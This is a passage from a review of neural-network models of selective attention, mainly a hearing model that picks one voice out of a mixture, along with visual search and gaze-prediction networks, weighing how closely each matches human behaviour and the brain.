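In the main experiment, 195 people did the same task online and chose from the same 800 words. The target ranged from 3 decibels louder than the distractor to 9 decibels quieter, where the distractor had about eight times the target's power. People and the model made more errors as the target got quieter, and by similar amounts. With a single competing talker, both did better when that talker was a different sex from the target or spoke Mandarin. The network doesn't understand speech, so its advantage with Mandarin must have a simpler cause, perhaps that Mandarin speech rarely resembles any of its 800 English words.

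Reports of the wrong talker's words are the most telling errors to compare, because they come from selecting the wrong voice rather than from mishearing. People and the model both made these errors rarely, but more often when the target was quiet and when the two talkers were of the same sex. People made slightly more of them than the model did.

Griffith and colleagues then tested 90 people with altered speech. Ordinary voiced speech is harmonic, meaning its frequencies are multiples of one fundamental frequency, heard as pitch. The researchers shifted the frequencies in some clips so that they were no longer multiples of one fundamental, and turned other clips into whispers. When only one voice was speaking, people understood ordinary, shifted and whispered speech about equally well. With a second voice of the same kind, they did somewhat worse on shifted speech than on ordinary speech,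 and much worse on whispers. The model showed the same pattern, although the match was less exact here.

The model also matched people closely across 43 kinds of background sound, with a correlation of 0.98 after correction for measurement noise. This is only weak evidence of human-like attention, because earlier hearing models that cannot select a voice also match people on such backgrounds.

For location, the researchers simulated two published experiments. In one, 18 people listened to a talker in front of them while two distractors moved apart, one to each side. This arrangement keeps the distractors equally loud at both ears, so listeners can't just rely on the quieter ear. As the distractors moved from 0 to 40 degrees away, people could understand the talker at lower volumes, and the model improved by a similar amount.

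The other experiment used an illusion. If a sound comes from two loudspeakers a few milliseconds apart, people hear it as coming from the one that started first, probably because the brain treats the later copy as an echo. When the target and distractor came from the same loudspeaker, also playing the distractor from another loudspeaker 4 milliseconds earlier, so that it seemed to come from there, helped 56 listeners understand the target, even though it added distracting sound. It helped the model too. The network had evidently learned to deal with echoes from its simulated rooms and could use a sound's apparent location to select the target.

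### Two predictions

Testing a network takes little effort, so Griffith and colleagues ran the network on every combination of target and distractor locations and looked for effects that nobody had properly tested in people. They found that moving the distractor up or down helped the network much less than moving it the same distance sideways. The network also needed much less separation between target and distractor when the target was straight ahead than when it was off to one side.

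To test the first prediction, 33 people sat in the middle of a hemisphere of 133 loudspeakers and listened for a target with distractors 0, 10 or 60 degrees away. Separation helped them much more when it was horizontal. To test the second, 28 people faced either the target or a point 90 degrees to one side of it. When the target was at their side, they needed a much larger separation between it and the distractor to get the same benefit.

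These predictions were successful, because the network produced both effects before the researchers tested them in people. They are weaker evidence about attention, because the ears may explain much of both effects. Horizontal position changes the timing and loudness differences between the ears, whereas height mainly changes the mix of frequencies at each ear, which a second voice easily obscures. People also locate sounds more precisely straight ahead than at the side. Griffith and colleagues found both asymmetries in the output of their simulated inner ear, before the model applied any attention. A different selection mechanism with the same input might therefore have made the same predictions.

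People also did somewhat better than the model in both experiments. They started at about its level and improved with practice, possibly by getting used to the room's acoustics. The model couldn't improve because its weights stayed fixed after training.

### Late selection

To find where the network selects the target voice, Griffith and colleagues compared its activity for the mixture with its activity for each voice alone, keeping the gains set for the target throughout. In all ten network designs, activity for the mixture resembled activity for the target clearly more than activity for the distractor only in the late stages. Networks with random weights didn't show this pattern, so training produced it. In people too, attention to a voice strengthens its representation mainly in later auditory areas. The brain may therefore select late because that works best for speech, rather than because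 its wiring prevents earlier selection.

It would be a mistake to conclude that only late gains matter. The researchers trained four alternative networks based on the best of the ten designs, and compared each with people across 200 experimental conditions:

| Use of the sample | Variance explained (r²) | Typical difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| Gains at every stage | 0.96 | 7 points |
| Gains at the inner ear only | 0.92 | 13 points |
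| Gains after normalization instead of before | 0.87 | 17 points |
| No gains, sample supplied as extra input | 0.86 | 16 points |
| Gains at the last stage only | 0.45 | 22 points |

The network with gains only at the last stage was by far the least human-like, and separating the voices in space did not help it. An analysis of the units' tuning suggests that this is because many early units respond to location but few late ones do, so a gain applied at the last stage has little location information to act on. Tuning to words instead increases toward the later stages. The gains evidently start acting at early stages, although their effect becomes obvious only at later ones.

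This seems to contradict Lindsay and Miller, who found that gains for object categories work best in the last layers, but the tasks differ. Their network searched for a category and reported that same category, which the late layers represent best. The hearing network selects by voice and location but reports a word. Similarly, DCnet selects objects by colour but reports how many there are, and it too depends mainly on its early gains.

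The r² values overstate how closely the alternatives match people, because any reasonable word recogniser does worse as the background gets louder, and this accounts for much of the variation between conditions. Even the network without gains had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people across conditions. The last column is more informative, but the alternatives were also generally less accurate at the task, which explains some of their distance from people. Griffith and colleagues also think it likely that a larger network with more data could do without built-in gains, perhaps by learning to imitate them. The comparison therefore shows that gains make human-like selection easier to learn, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

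### Are selection errors unavoidable?

Griffith and colleagues think people sometimes report the wrong talker's word because the two voices are too similar to separate reliably, rather than because of poor listening. Their network learned to do the task as well as its design allowed and was not subject to fatigue or boredom, yet it confused the same kinds of voices about as often as people did. They conclude that human selection errors "may partly be an inevitable consequence" of the overlap between voices, and add that lapses and distraction surely cause others.

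The cautious version of this claim is reasonable. A stronger version, that most such errors are unavoidable, would need evidence that no system could do better with the same sounds. Training finds a good solution for one kind of network, but not necessarily the best possible one. People outperformed the model after some practice with the loudspeakers, so at least some of its mistakes there were avoidable.

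The design also discards information that could help with similar voices. The network averages its response to the sample over time, so the gains don't capture timing, such as the rhythm of someone's speech. The gains also depend only on the sample, not on the distractor. If both talkers have low voices but only one has a nasal tone, it would be best to rely less on pitch and more on tone. The network can't make that adjustment because it sets its gains before the distractor appears. In vision, Borji and Itti's calculations show that the best gains depend on what the target has to be distinguished from. Griffith and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting the mixture influence the gains. If that reduced the network's confusions between similar voices, fewer of the errors people make would seem unavoidable.

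They name two other limitations. The network always needs a recording of the target voice, whereas a person can follow an instruction to listen to someone on the left, or recall a friend's voice from memory. People can also try harder when listening gets difficult, while the network's gain functions stay the same however hard the task is.

### Reaction times in visual search

In vision, Govindarajan and colleagues compared DCnet with well-known findings about how long people take to find a target. DCnet has no reaction times because it runs for a fixed number of steps, so they instead used the entropy of its final answer, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer, entropy is 1 bit if the network gives each option a probability of 50%, and 0.08 bits if it gives one option 99%.

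Researchers retrained DCnet to report whether a letter L was present among Ts, or a T among Ls. People take longer at this when the distractors point in many directions than when they all point the same way, and DCnet was also more uncertain when the directions varied. In another task, DCnet had to find a disc of a given colour among one to seven others. People notice the target at once, however many distractors there are, if its colour is very different from theirs. If the colours are similar, each extra distractor slows the search. Likewise, DCnet's uncertainty rose with the number of distractors when the colours were similar (correlation 0.55), but not when they were very different (−0.11). A second measure of uncertainty, averaged over time, gave correlations of 0.92 for similar colours and 0.20 for very different ones.

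DCnet did not reproduce the well-established finding that people take longer to decide that a target is absent than to find one that is present. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, was no higher when the target was absent. Govindarajan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a poor measure of reaction time. The network's design may also be responsible. People plausibly take longer because they keep looking before they give up, but DCnet runs for a fixed number of steps, so it can't search for longer when the target is absent.

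The successes are also limited evidence of human-like attention, because almost any classifier, with or without top-down attention, becomes less certain when the target and distractors look more alike. Repeating the tests with DCnet's gains switched off would show how much of the pattern depends on those gains.

### Face and scene units

Konkle and Alvarez compared their network with the brain-imaging experiment by O'Craven, Downing and Kanwisher, in which people attended to either a face or a house shown in the same place. They first looked for face units and scene units the way imaging researchers look for face and scene areas in the brain. They showed the network 80 pictures from each of five categories, which were faces, bodies, objects, scenes and words. A unit counted as a face unit if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other four categories.

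Konkle and Alvarez then blended faces with scenes and steered the network towards one or the other, using its average output for that kind of picture. For the same blended image, face units responded more when the network was steered towards faces, and scene units responded more when it was steered towards scenes. The effect has the same direction as in the brain, but they describe the match as qualitative and don't compare the sizes of the effects.

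The result is close to what one would expect from the design, since the steering vector is the pattern that faces produce at the output, and the feedback has learned to strengthen the features that go with such a pattern. The original experiment's more surprising finding was that attention to motion also raised the response to an irrelevant moving face. Reproducing that would be a much harder test, but it can't be done with a network that receives only still images.

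The same network also predicts the activity of visual neurons better than a standard AlexNet does, but little of the improvement comes from attention. With no goal set, the correlation with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex was 0.358 for the standard network, 0.393 for Konkle and Alvarez's network on its first pass, before feedback had any effect, and 0.400 on the modulated pass. In V2, their network did slightly worse than the standard one.

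### Where people look

Eye movements offer a more direct test, because they show what a person selects from moment to moment. *TDSal* (Mizrakli and Capin, 2026) trained a network to predict where people look in a photograph while doing a particular task, such as counting the people in it or judging their emotions. A small transformer takes in a written description of the task along with the image features. The network learned from 1,377 pairs of an image and a map of where people looked, across four tasks. Its predictions for test images had a correlation of 0.64 with the human maps.

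Removing the task description made almost no difference. The correlation was 0.65 without it, and the network scored about the same or slightly better on most other measures. The correlation rose to 0.69 when Mizrakli and Capin removed the transformer that combines the task with the image. They trained each version only once, so small differences mean little, but the task description clearly wasn't responsible for the good scores.

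People tend to look at some things, such as faces, whatever they are doing, so a network can predict much of where they look without knowing their goal. Mizrakli and Capin argue that overall scores can fail to show whether predictions shift appropriately with the task, and they give examples of predictions that do. A fairer test would check whether the attention map predicted for one task matches where people look during that task better than where they look during another task with the same photograph. Zhang came closer to such a test by comparing vision-language models with people under matching and differing goals.

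In *Modelling attention control using a convolutional neural network*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019) predicted how quickly people's eyes reach a target. In their experiment, 26 students read the name of a category and then looked for a member of it among six objects. People find a target faster when the category name is specific, such as "taxi" instead of "vehicle".

To explain this, Yu and colleagues ran 50 pictures of each specific category through a network and looked for features that appeared in nearly all of them. They scored each feature by dividing its average response by its standard deviation. A feature that averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 3, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 12 scores 0.5. Taxis share many high-scoring features and vehicles in general share few, so the number of these features predicts how well a category's name can guide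 the eyes. A network with layers modelled on areas of the visual cortex made better predictions than AlexNet and one other network.

The network in this study receives no goal signal, so its activity is the same whatever the student is looking for. It can still predict an effect of top-down attention, because the effect depends partly on which features a category's members share.

### Behaviour and mechanism

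A match in behaviour is therefore only a first step towards showing that a network works like the brain. MIT News' *How the brain handles the “cocktail party problem”* (2026) describes the hearing study as the first to show that boosting the target's features "is enough to explain how the brain solves the cocktail party problem". The experiments support "enough" in the sense that a network with such gains can behave much as people do. They don't show that the brain uses the same method. The network without gains came close in many conditions, so other methods can produce similar results.

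The behavioural match is also based on averages. Griffith and colleagues compared the share of correct answers in each condition, so a model and a group of people could both score 60% while failing on different clips. Comparing errors clip by clip would be a stricter test and might distinguish networks with similar average scores.

For some purposes, a model only needs to match people's average behaviour. According to MIT News, the researchers are using this kind of model to simulate listening through a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve electrically. If the model correctly predicted which voices implant users confuse, engineers could use it to test new designs even if the brain selects voices differently.

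The hearing model has some support as a description of the brain. Multiplying activity and then normalizing it fits recordings from single neurons, and selection appears late in both the model and the brain. The match is weaker for the source of the gains. Each stage of the network stores its own response to the sample and calculates its gains from that, with no signal traveling from later stages to earlier ones. In the brain, experiments point to signals from frontal areas and to feedback between visual areas. Griffith and colleagues leave open how the brain stores the target and delivers the gains.

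Konkle and Alvarez's network has long-range feedback, but nobody has compared its steering with human performance across hundreds of conditions, as Griffith and colleagues did for hearing. DCnet is more like the brain in other respects. It has separate excitatory and inhibitory units, and it learns how fast they respond. After training, its early layers responded faster than its late ones. However, it lacks feedback between distant areas, and its gains are fixed once the cue ends.

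None of these models reproduces how attention develops over time. People need a moment to direct their attention, whereas the hearing model applies its gains at full strength throughout the mixture. People also adjust what they are listening for as they go. They can follow a voice as its pitch and other qualities change, and they can start with a vague goal, such as any woman's voice, and presumably refine it once they hear her. If a speaker begins a sentence quietly in a low voice and ends it in an excited high one, the hearing model keeps suppressing high pitch because its gains still reflect the sample.
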